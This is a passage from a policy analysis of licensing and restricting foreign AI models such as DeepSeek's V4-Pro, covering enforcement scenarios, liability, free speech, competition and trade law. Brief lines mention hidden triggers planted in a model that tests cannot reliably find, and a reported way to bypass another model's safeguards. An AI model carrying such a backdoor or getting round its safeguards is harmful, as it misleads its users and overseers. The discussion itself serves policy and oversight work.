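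Cloud providers could supply better evidence, because they know how much their customers used V4-Pro before and after 20 October. But a fall in use might only mean that customers had moved to a newer model.

### A company with its own copy

Ridgeway, an invented company based in Ohio, illustrates what each order would do. It sells software that summarises patients' records. In August 2026 it downloaded V4-Pro and trained it further on its own examples. It runs the resulting model on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the 893 gigabytes of weights. Its customers are 40 private hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency.

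1. **Apple and Google remove DeepSeek's app, and internet providers block its website.** Nothing changes for Ridgeway.
2. **Hugging Face deletes the weights.** Ridgeway's copy keeps working, but the company has to look elsewhere for the next version.
3. **Microsoft withdraws V4-Pro from Azure.** Competitors that relied on Azure have to switch models. Ridgeway does not.
4. **DHS issues its order.** Veterans Affairs has to remove the software. The 40 hospitals can keep it.
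5. **A licensing authority orders Ridgeway to stop using V4-Pro.** This is the only order that requires Ridgeway to switch off its copy.

The fifth order depends on the authority knowing about the copy. It could find out from a compulsory disclosure, a hospital's questions to its supplier, or an employee. An inspector who then visited Ridgeway could not rely on a fingerprint, because the extra training changed the files. But this kind of training usually changes the weights only a little, so a layer-by-layer comparison would show that Ridgeway's weights closely match V4-Pro's. The weights of a model that another company had trained from scratch would not match. Without access to the server, the inspector could only compare the two models' answers, which is weaker evidence.

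If Ridgeway agreed to delete the model, the inspector could watch the server being erased but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy on a portable drive. The authority would therefore need a signed statement from a senior manager and a serious penalty for lying.

Letting a hospital supplier like Ridgeway keep V4-Pro under conditions may be better than making it delete the model. The authority could require Ridgeway to run the model on a closed network, keep logs, have a human check the summaries, and test for hidden triggers as thoroughly as current methods allow. The authority would then know where the copy was. A flat ban would give Ridgeway a reason to hide its copy and would have no effect on a criminal with the same files.

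### Wider bans on Chinese models

DHS named only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so Ridgeway could rebuild its software for Veterans Affairs on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and still comply. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would close that gap. It would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council list AI from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

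Another bill, described in CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, is narrower than the DHS order. It covers the DeepSeek application and successor applications or services from High Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, or a company High Flyer owns. It arguably doesn't cover a copy of V4-Pro that Microsoft runs.

Some officials want to restrict private companies as well. In July 2026, Axios reported that Kimi K3 had revived efforts inside the Trump administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). The disclosure rule that Reuters described in November would be much milder and would give the government a list of users it does not have now.

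Congress could also use the government's purchasing power to discourage private use. Since August 2020, American agencies have generally been unable to contract with a company that uses certain equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, even if the equipment is unrelated to the government's work. A similar rule for DeepSeek would make Ridgeway choose between V4-Pro and its contract with Veterans Affairs. The rule would reach thousands of contractors without requiring a new regulator, but it wouldn't affect companies that sell nothing to the government.

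The Commerce Department might also use the power behind its Kaspersky ban. That power covers the use of foreign technology as well as its sale, and it rests largely on the same emergency law that Trump used against TikTok in 2020. Ridgeway could argue that published weights are informational materials, which the law protects.

**The Entity List.** Foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but as of June 2026 the administration had delayed adding them to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

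Listing DeepSeek would do little to limit the use of V4-Pro in the United States, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading the model's weights sends DeepSeek nothing. Even paying for DeepSeek's API would not in itself break the rules, although many companies' lawyers would advise against it. Listing would mainly affect DeepSeek's future models, if it made chips and software harder for the company to get.

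Listing could also cause accidental breaches. An American engineer who privately sent DeepSeek a technical fix for V4-Pro might be exporting technology without a licence. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could still discuss technical standards in meetings that Huawei attended, and the Commerce Department clarified the rules in 2020.

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Under penalties taken from export control law, a wilful breach could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban exports of AI to China and joint research with Chinese organisations.

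An import ban is an awkward way to control downloadable model weights. Ridgeway already has V4-Pro, so continuing to run it would not be an import. Another company that downloaded the weights from a Hugging Face server in the United States could argue that the import took place earlier, when DeepSeek uploaded them. A student who downloaded a small Chinese translation model from a server in Shanghai would have a much weaker defence. A drafter who wants to control use should write a rule that covers use and applies only to models above a minimum size or level of capability.

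### Making the deployer answer for an absent developer

The AI LEAD Act, the Senate's product liability bill, would instead let companies like Ridgeway keep using an imported model, but they might have to pay for the harm it causes.

Under the bill, a deployer normally takes on a developer's liability only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. But if the developer is beyond the court's reach, the injured person can hold the deployer liable as if it had developed the system.

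Suppose Ridgeway's software leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, and a patient nearly dies. If a defect in V4-Pro was the cause and no American court has jurisdiction over DeepSeek, the patient could sue Ridgeway for the defect. The hospital might be liable too, because the bill defines deployers to include those who use a system as well as those who operate it. Since Ridgeway retrained the model, the patient could also argue that the company had substantially modified V4-Pro, which would make Ridgeway liable even if a court had jurisdiction over DeepSeek.

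Texas already has a similar rule for ordinary products. A shop that sells a defective heater is usually not liable for the manufacturer's mistake, but it can be if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. This gives shops a reason to choose suppliers that customers can sue. For AI, insurers might strengthen that incentive by charging Ridgeway more to insure its use of V4-Pro than its use of a model whose developer has American assets.

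A Texas case from 2021 shows why the definitions matter. A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that a Chinese seller had listed on Amazon, and the family could not find the seller. Amazon had stored and shipped the product, but the Texas Supreme Court held that it was not a "seller" under the state's law because it never held title to the product. A cloud company could make a similar argument about a customer's copy of V4-Pro. The AI LEAD Act should specify whether a cloud company that hosts a model for its customers "operates" it.

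They should also make sure the exception applies when a court has jurisdiction over a developer that will not pay. A judgment against DeepSeek, for instance, would be worth little if all its money were in China. If DeepSeek appointed an American agent and consented to be sued, a rule based only on jurisdiction could leave the patient worse off than before.

The main objection is that Ridgeway would be paying for mistakes it could not have found. No test would reliably reveal a hidden trigger in V4-Pro, and DeepSeek would not have to tell Ridgeway how the model was trained. But the patient had even less chance of finding the defect, and Ridgeway chose the model and earned money from it. A more serious weakness is that a start-up may be unable to pay, though compulsory insurance for high-risk uses would help. Liability also does nothing about a criminal who uses V4-Pro to attack a power company.

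### Whether weights are protected speech

Ridgeway, Hugging Face or a university could argue that a ban on publishing or using weights violates the First Amendment. This argument is weaker against the DHS order because the government has more freedom to choose what it buys.

Courts have often treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician needed a government licence to publish encryption code online, where foreigners could read it. A panel of judges found in 1999 that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government then loosened the rules. *Bernstein*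 is therefore not binding, but anyone challenging a model approval requirement for weights would cite it.

The First Amendment may limit controls on downloading DeepSeek's weights even though the company is foreign. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only if the addressee asked for it. The decision protected the people receiving the mail. An American researcher who needs V4-Pro's weights to study its censorship could rely on that decision.

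Weights are also a tool for producing speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though these materials are not themselves speech. A novelist who writes with V4-Pro could compare a ban on the model to that tax.

The contrary argument is that weights express nothing. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, whereas a training process produces weights, which people use to make a machine do something. On this view, publishing V4-Pro is more like handing out an engine than an engineering textbook. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

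The comparison with an engine is fair for most users, who never look at the weights. It is less convincing for researchers, who study weights to learn how models work and publish their own so that others can check them. A court could protect that exchange of research and still allow limits on what a model does.

A similar case was *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a magazine had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the code was speech, but upheld an order to take it down because the law targeted what the program did. The court applied the test for content-neutral laws that the Supreme Court later used in the TikTok case.

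American courts would probably treat weights in much the same way. If so, the government could defend a ban on a model shown in tests to be capable of serious cyberattacks. It would have more trouble defending Hawley's import ban, which also covers harmless models. A judge might also ask what any ban achieves when people can download the same files from a Chinese website in two hours, so the government should be ready to show that a ban would reduce the number of people using the model.

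A drafter who wants approval to cover published weights can reduce the risk by copying the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The authority would have to decide within a short, fixed time. To keep the weights off American sites, it would have to go to court promptly and prove its case. The law should also let qualified researchers obtain refused weights for study, which would answer much of the objection based on *Lamont*.

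## Whether domestic developers are put at a disadvantage

A licence that binds Anthropic and OpenAI but not DeepSeek could hurt the companies that obey it. Suppose American developers must pay for audits and wait for permission before each release, while a developer in Hangzhou uploads its weights as soon as they are ready. Some American customers switch to the imported model, and the licensed developers lose revenue they would have spent on research. The authority also loses influence, because more of the AI used in the country comes from a company it cannot inspect. The licence also makes the country less safe if the imported model has weaker safeguards.

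RANE, a risk analysis company, raised a version of this objection in 2026, when the Trump administration limited the release of two American developers' models. It thought the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. The objection combines several claims that evidence can test:

- Complying with a licence costs enough to affect competition.
- Customers leave because of regulation, and not because foreign models are cheaper.
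- Foreign models are good enough to replace domestic ones.
- Developers will move abroad to avoid the licence.

### The cost of complying

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest rules then under discussion in Brussels for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The Future Society was arguing for strict rules, and its estimate is three years old.

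Official estimates of compliance costs can be far too low. AEI asked chatbots to play compliance officers facing a Californian rule on risk assessments. Two of them predicted 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, up to nearly five times the official estimate of 120. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but if The Future Society's estimate were too low by the same factor, compliance would cost at most about 6.5 percent of the investment in a model.

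Few customers would switch if a closed developer raised its price by 6.5 percent. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) gives average prices of about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. A closed developer charging the average price would then charge about $0.75. A fixed cost would burden a small developer more, which is a good reason for size tiers like those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

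Waiting for approval could hurt domestic developers more than the paperwork. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution puts Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones, according to Quartz (2026). A 30-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of that lead, and a six-month review could use up all of it. The delays would not add up across releases as long as the developer kept working on its next model during the wait. Drafters worried about competition should therefore focus mainly on setting a firm deadline for decisions.

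### The access order of June 2026

Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

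The department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day under similar limits. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 partners got access at first and that the government had to approve each customer. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its limits voluntary, though it had adopted them at the government's request, and said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

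The department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and the company planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Moonshot argues that it had only 15 days to copy Fable 5, but it counts from when access returned and leaves out the three days in June when customers could already use the model.

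Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The other is a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

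Both are doubtful grounds for cutting off every foreigner. The law firm points out that Commerce concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released any technology to them. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The head of the export control bureau later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)).

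This was not AI licensing, because the letter required a "license" only for exports. Under a firm licence or model approval, a developer knows in advance what it must show, but Anthropic received its order after the release and had no published standard to meet. The order also concerned who used the models, so Americans could have kept Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from foreigners at short notice.

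The episode is still a useful test of the objection, because it was harsher than most licensing proposals. The government took one of the strongest American models off the market overnight and did nothing to its Chinese competitors. If regulation drives customers to Chinese models, some sign of it should have appeared. But the test is limited because it lasted 18 days, few companies could have built much on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models.

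### What customers did in June

The best before-and-after figures come from a personal blog. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) counted the tokens that users sent to each developer's models through the broker OpenRouter. OpenRouter users can switch models in minutes, so a rush to Chinese models should have shown up there early. The table totals the blog's figures by country.

| Share of tokens on OpenRouter | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
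|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Z.ai and four other Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The blog's figures don't show a shift towards China. The five Chinese developers together had a slightly smaller share at the end of June than before the order. The blog concludes that Z.ai took Anthropic's customers, but much of Z.ai's gain seems to have come from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. The American developers lost about three percentage points, while developers outside the table gained more. Anthropic's traffic was still about a fifth higher than in the week before it launched Fable 5, because OpenRouter's total traffic was growing.

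Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order, and *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the release the market's reply. But a cheap and capable model would have attracted users whenever it was released.

Payment records also show no shift away from Anthropic. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), by the payments company Ramp, reports that the share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 percent. Ramp also tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which offer Chinese and other open models alongside closed ones. Among businesses that spend money on AI, 4.5 percent used such a platform in January, 5.8 percent in June and 6.4 percent in August. The share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month both before and after the order.

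Damage to trust abroad could take longer to appear, because a government that picks a supplier next year may still remember the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen and published two days after the order. The city had probably started work well before 12 June, so this is poor evidence that the order changed its choice.

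### How much American companies use Chinese models

Published figures on the use of Chinese models range from a few percent to a large majority, mostly because they count different things.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports OpenRouter's worldwide token counts, while Quartz gives a figure for American companies on the same platform. Both leave out companies that buy directly from a developer. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates companies' spending from a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. Menlo invests in Anthropic. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks downloads of open models and the new versions people make from them, which shows what developers experiment with but not how much anyone uses the results.

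| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yicai Global | Tokens on OpenRouter worldwide, week to 22 November 2026 | 53% went to Chinese models |
| Quartz | American companies' tokens on OpenRouter, February to early July 2026 | Over 30% every week, with a peak of 46% |
| Menlo Ventures | Companies' use of models and spending on them, September 2026 | Open models from all countries had 19% of use and 4% of spending |
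| Ramp | American businesses with AI spending, August 2026 | 6.4% paid a model-serving platform |
| *The ATOM Report* | New adapted versions of open models, February 2026 | 70% came from Chinese models |

In the Menlo survey, 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese models, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). Open models made up only 4 percent of all model spending, so the Chinese share of the total was about 3.6 percent. Not all of that money reaches China, because an American cloud company that hosts Kimi or DeepSeek keeps what its customers pay unless it has agreed to share it.

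The lost sales could be larger than 3.6 percent, because the same work would have cost more on an American closed model. If companies had done all their open-model work on closed models at the average closed price, closed developers' sales would have been about 23 percent higher. This is an upper limit, since companies would not have paid five times as much for all of that work.

Chinese models were popular before the June order. They have led American models on OpenRouter every week since the week ending 3 May, and American companies' use of them was already above 30 percent in February.

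### Why companies choose them

Companies that switch to Chinese models mostly cite cost. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was paying more for model access than for its staff. In June it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4 and cut the cost of running its product by about 95 percent, 凤凰网 reports. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending.

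Fortune (2026) found that other companies want to adapt a model or keep their data away from its developer. A company can do both by running downloaded weights. Many still use American models for their hardest or most sensitive work. In Ramp's June data, 96.4 percent of the businesses that used a model-serving platform also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, blamed the administration's changing demands for pushing customers towards China. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, asked Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about this claim. Bresnick thought customers were turning to China mainly because of cost and the ability to adapt a model, though he agreed that unpredictable policy made the problem worse.

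The evidence on prices supports Bresnick. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some businesses have also moved to cheaper American models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, to save money. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices that summer. A licensing authority has little influence over this competition, which would continue without a licence.

### How close the foreign models are

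Chan's estimate fits CAISI's figure of about eight months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gap depends on the task. GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a prominent public test of agents, at about a fifth of the price, but did much worse on CAISI's private software test.

Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier but had lost much of the price advantage. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that K3 was not clearly cheaper than competing frontier models after accounting for its speed and the number of tokens it used. After its release, share prices fell most at other Chinese AI developers. British and American testers found K3 well behind the best American models at attacking computer networks.

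The objection is strongest for routine work such as summarising documents, where a model eight months behind is good enough, and weakest for the most dangerous abilities, which are the main reason for licensing frontier models. A licence on American developers can cover those abilities for some months before a Chinese model matches them.

### Whether developers would move

There is little evidence that AI developers relocate to avoid safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would not help because the bill also covered companies outside California. The governor vetoed it, so OpenAI's warning was never tested. California's lighter law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic still had its headquarters in San Francisco that July. But SB 53 does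 not make developers wait for permission, so a licence requirement could have a stronger effect.

Companies move for other reasons. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, after American limits on investment in Chinese AI raised questions about its funding. But Manus built its product on other companies' models. A frontier developer would have to move many more researchers and find enough computing power in the new country.

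A developer would gain little by moving abroad if the law covers anyone who offers a model in the country. An American developer that reincorporated in Singapore would still need the same approval to sell to Americans. Moving would let a developer avoid only a licence tied to incorporation or training inside the country.

The June order gave developers a stronger reason to move staff abroad than a licence would. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them are citizens or permanent residents and were not covered by the order, but a laboratory that might have to lock out the others overnight could reasonably open an office in London. A drafter can avoid creating this incentive by leaving nationality out of the licence.

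### Which replies work for which route

The best models are still mostly domestic, so customers who need them have to buy from a licensed developer, no matter how weaker foreign models arrive. This lead stops protecting domestic developers first in the case of downloaded weights. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model that is good enough for a task, companies can keep using it for that task however far ahead the American developers get.

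Foreign developers have a reason to comply with licensing because they want access to the market. This incentive is strongest for a developer's own service. DeepSeek, for example, earns money from each API customer and loses it if the authority blocks the service. The incentive is weaker when a domestic cloud hosts the model and collects the payments, and it disappears for free downloads. Chinese developers' small share of American spending also weakens the threat of exclusion, because it suggests that the Chinese developers have little to lose, as well as that domestic developers have lost little to them.

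**A rule on the product applies to domestic and foreign developers alike.** If every model needs approval before Microsoft may host it, DeepSeek and OpenAI face the same test and the same wait on that route. For a foreign developer's own service, equal treatment also depends on the authority being willing to enforce the rule through app stores and network blocks. The rule does not ensure equal treatment for model weights that people have already downloaded, or for new ones they can get from a foreign website.

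Equal treatment also depends on the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would probably miss several leading Chinese models, so American developers could have duties that competitors with similarly capable models would not. The authority could correct this by also covering any model that performs as well as a licensed one in the authority's own tests.

Another reply is that China regulates its developers too. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed its filing procedure by the end of 2025, which answers the claim that Chinese companies face no review at home. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the procedure gives Beijing no power to recall copies held abroad.

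Domestic developers have a fair complaint about downloaded weights, and the authority can address part of it by regulating the businesses that use the models. Ridgeway, the invented hospital supplier, should have to keep the same logs and run the same checks whether its software uses its own copy of V4-Pro or a licensed American model. Ridgeway could still choose V4-Pro for its price, but could not use it to avoid the rules.

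## Trade rules, retaliation and recognition between governments

A licensing rule that treats foreign and domestic models alike addresses much of the complaint from domestic developers and is the easiest kind to defend when a foreign government objects. That government could bring a case under a trade agreement, but it is more likely to retaliate with tariffs or bans, or to tell its developers not to cooperate.

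### What trade law requires

The United States, the EU and China all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit how members treat one another's goods and services. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a member may not treat Chinese services worse than similar French ones. Under the national treatment rule, it may not treat foreign goods or services worse than domestic ones, though for services this applies only in sectors the member has listed. All three have listed computer services. WTO judges have not decided whether a chatbot counts as a computer service, or whether downloaded weights are a good or a service. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI, but assume that it does because WTO judges have applied old commitments to new technology.

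A member can break these rules for certain reasons, such as protecting life, health or public order, if the measure is necessary and does not discriminate arbitrarily. To judge necessity, WTO panels weigh four things:

- how important the protected interest is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how far the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

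Exemptions for domestic companies can defeat this defence. In a case decided in 2005, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting from abroad. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the same ban to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. An AI law could fail in the same way if it let established American developers test their own models while DeepSeek had to wait for a government test.

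### Testing every model or excluding some by origin

An American law could require every model above some level of capability to pass the same test, or it could exclude all models from listed countries, as Senator Hawley's import ban would do for China.

| | Same test for every model | Exclusion by country of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation rule | Complies if officials apply the test evenly | Breaks it |
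| National treatment | Complies if domestic models get no exemption or faster decision | Breaks it in the listed sectors |
| Likely defence | Protection of life and public order | Essential security interests |
| Weakest point | Conditions of use might work as well as a refusal | The ban also covers harmless models |

Suppose an authority applied the first law and refused V4-Pro because tests showed that it could help with serious cyberattacks. China could hardly dispute the importance of preventing such attacks, but it could argue that the refusal achieved little, since anyone can download the weights, and that American clouds could have offered the model with extra safeguards. The authority would have a much better answer if it had first considered conditions of use and recorded why they were not enough. Under WTO rules on services, licensing criteria should also be objective and decisions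 should come within a reasonable time, so a firm deadline would help with trade disputes as well as with competition.

The exclusion law would have to rely on the security exception, which lets a member do what "it considers necessary" for its essential security. But the exception applies only in certain circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists, and in 2022 another panel rejected the United States' use of the exception to defend a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. The United States maintains that no panel may review its security decisions.

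An emergency would be hard to claim at the moment. When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said that relations had generally kept a "stable and positive trajectory", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi.

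An exclusion law also has to define how a model's origin is determined. R1 1776 began as a Chinese model and was retrained by an American company, so its origin is debatable. A law that requires testing for every model avoids this problem because it applies regardless of origin.

Government purchasing mostly falls outside these rules. The WTO has a separate agreement on procurement, which China has not joined, so the order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies is much less open to challenge under trade law than a ban on private use would be.

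Trade law also has little force against the United States, which has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body stopped working in December 2019, so a member that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. The EU and China have both joined a substitute appeals system, so a European approval law could face a binding ruling if China complained. In October 2020 China told a WTO meeting that American measures against TikTok and WeChat broke the rules, but it did not bring a formal case.

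### Requests for source code

Some newer trade agreements limit a government's power to demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each country from requiring access to the source code of another member country's software, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of import, sale or use. A regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if it protects the code from disclosure.

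The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in December 2024, has a similar clause for mass-market software. The clause has no express exception for regulators, though the agreement's general exceptions would apply. A British law that made every applicant hand over its source code could therefore breach the clause if applied to Cohere, a Canadian developer. The clause would not protect DeepSeek or OpenAI, because China and the United States are not members of the CPTPP.

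It is unclear whether these clauses cover model weights. Weights are produced by training rather than written by a person, but a developer could argue that they express an algorithm. The safest approach is to ask every applicant for documents and testing access, and to demand code or weights only in particular inspections, with strict rules on who may see them. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting source code clauses in WTO talks, partly to leave room for regulating technology companies.

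### Retaliation

China's commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory, urged Washington to revoke it and asked for better use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that the ministry also promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause "substantive harm" to China's interests.

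The ministry did not say what those measures would be, and it had made a similar threat in July over the accusations against Moonshot. This is weak evidence about how China would respond to a licensing law, because losing federal customers probably does DeepSeek little harm, whereas a refusal of approval could shut it out of American clouds and app stores.

China has gone further in other technology disputes. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron, after the United States tightened its chip controls. In a deal two years later, China promised to end its retaliation against American chipmakers and other large companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). As part of the deal, the United States suspended a rule for a year that had extended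 its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

A government can therefore negotiate an end to retaliation, but it may have to give up a restriction in return. The delay in adding DeepSeek to the Entity List shows that AI restrictions can be traded away too. To keep the refusal of a license on safety grounds out of a tariff deal, the law could give the decision to an official whom the president cannot easily overrule, and allow a reversal only on the basis of new test results.

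The EU has faced similar pressure from the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the United States.

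These disputes were mainly about online platforms and taxes, but a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act could easily provoke the same response. Such threats sometimes work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, but the EU fined X despite the August threat. The Commission can reduce the risk of retaliation by sending Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions it sends the American companies.

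### When a home government forbids disclosure

A developer's own government may prevent it from answering a foreign regulator. China's Data Security Law already restricts what companies may give to foreign law enforcement, and new export controls could add to these restrictions.

On 16 October, Beijing published the draft limits Chan mentions on exporting certain advanced AI models. DHS filed its notice three days later, so the draft was not a response to it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 technologies. It would control the deployment of restricted models overseas but let foreigners use them through websites, apps and APIs. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed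 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The effect on a foreign regulator would depend on the model:

- V4-Pro's weights are already public, so officials could go on testing them.
- If the final list covered Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max, giving European evaluators a copy to run on their own machines would probably need a Chinese licence. They could still test it through the API.
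- Training code and technical records could count as exports of technology for any model, open or closed.

If developers needed a licence under the draft before publishing weights, Beijing could also stop a dangerous model before anyone abroad had a copy, which no importing country can do. But Beijing would decide according to its own interests, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

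China can also forbid its companies to comply with foreign AI licensing rules. In 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned several Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply with the sanctions, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A similar order on AI licensing would put Alibaba, which does business in both China and the US, in a much worse position than DeepSeek, which could simply obey Beijing.

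American rules can also hinder European regulators. If the June order that kept Fable 5 from foreign nationals had lasted into August, when the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Anthropic would have needed an American licence before letting the Office's evaluators test the model.

The drafter has to decide who bears the consequences of such a conflict. A fine seems unfair if the developer asked its government for permission and did not get it. But an exception would reward governments for passing secrecy laws, because their developers could then enter the market with less scrutiny. A sensible compromise is to waive the fine if the developer can show that it applied for permission at home, but still apply the stricter conditions for uninspected models.

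### Certifying countries

Under recognition, a government would accept another government's inspection or licence in place of its own. For example, it could rely on Chinese officials to inspect a developer in Hangzhou, where they already have jurisdiction. Recognition is the most promising way for a government to oversee training abroad, but it has to trust the foreign officials who inspect and license developers.

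Trager and colleagues propose a system that certifies countries instead of companies or models. It would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization.
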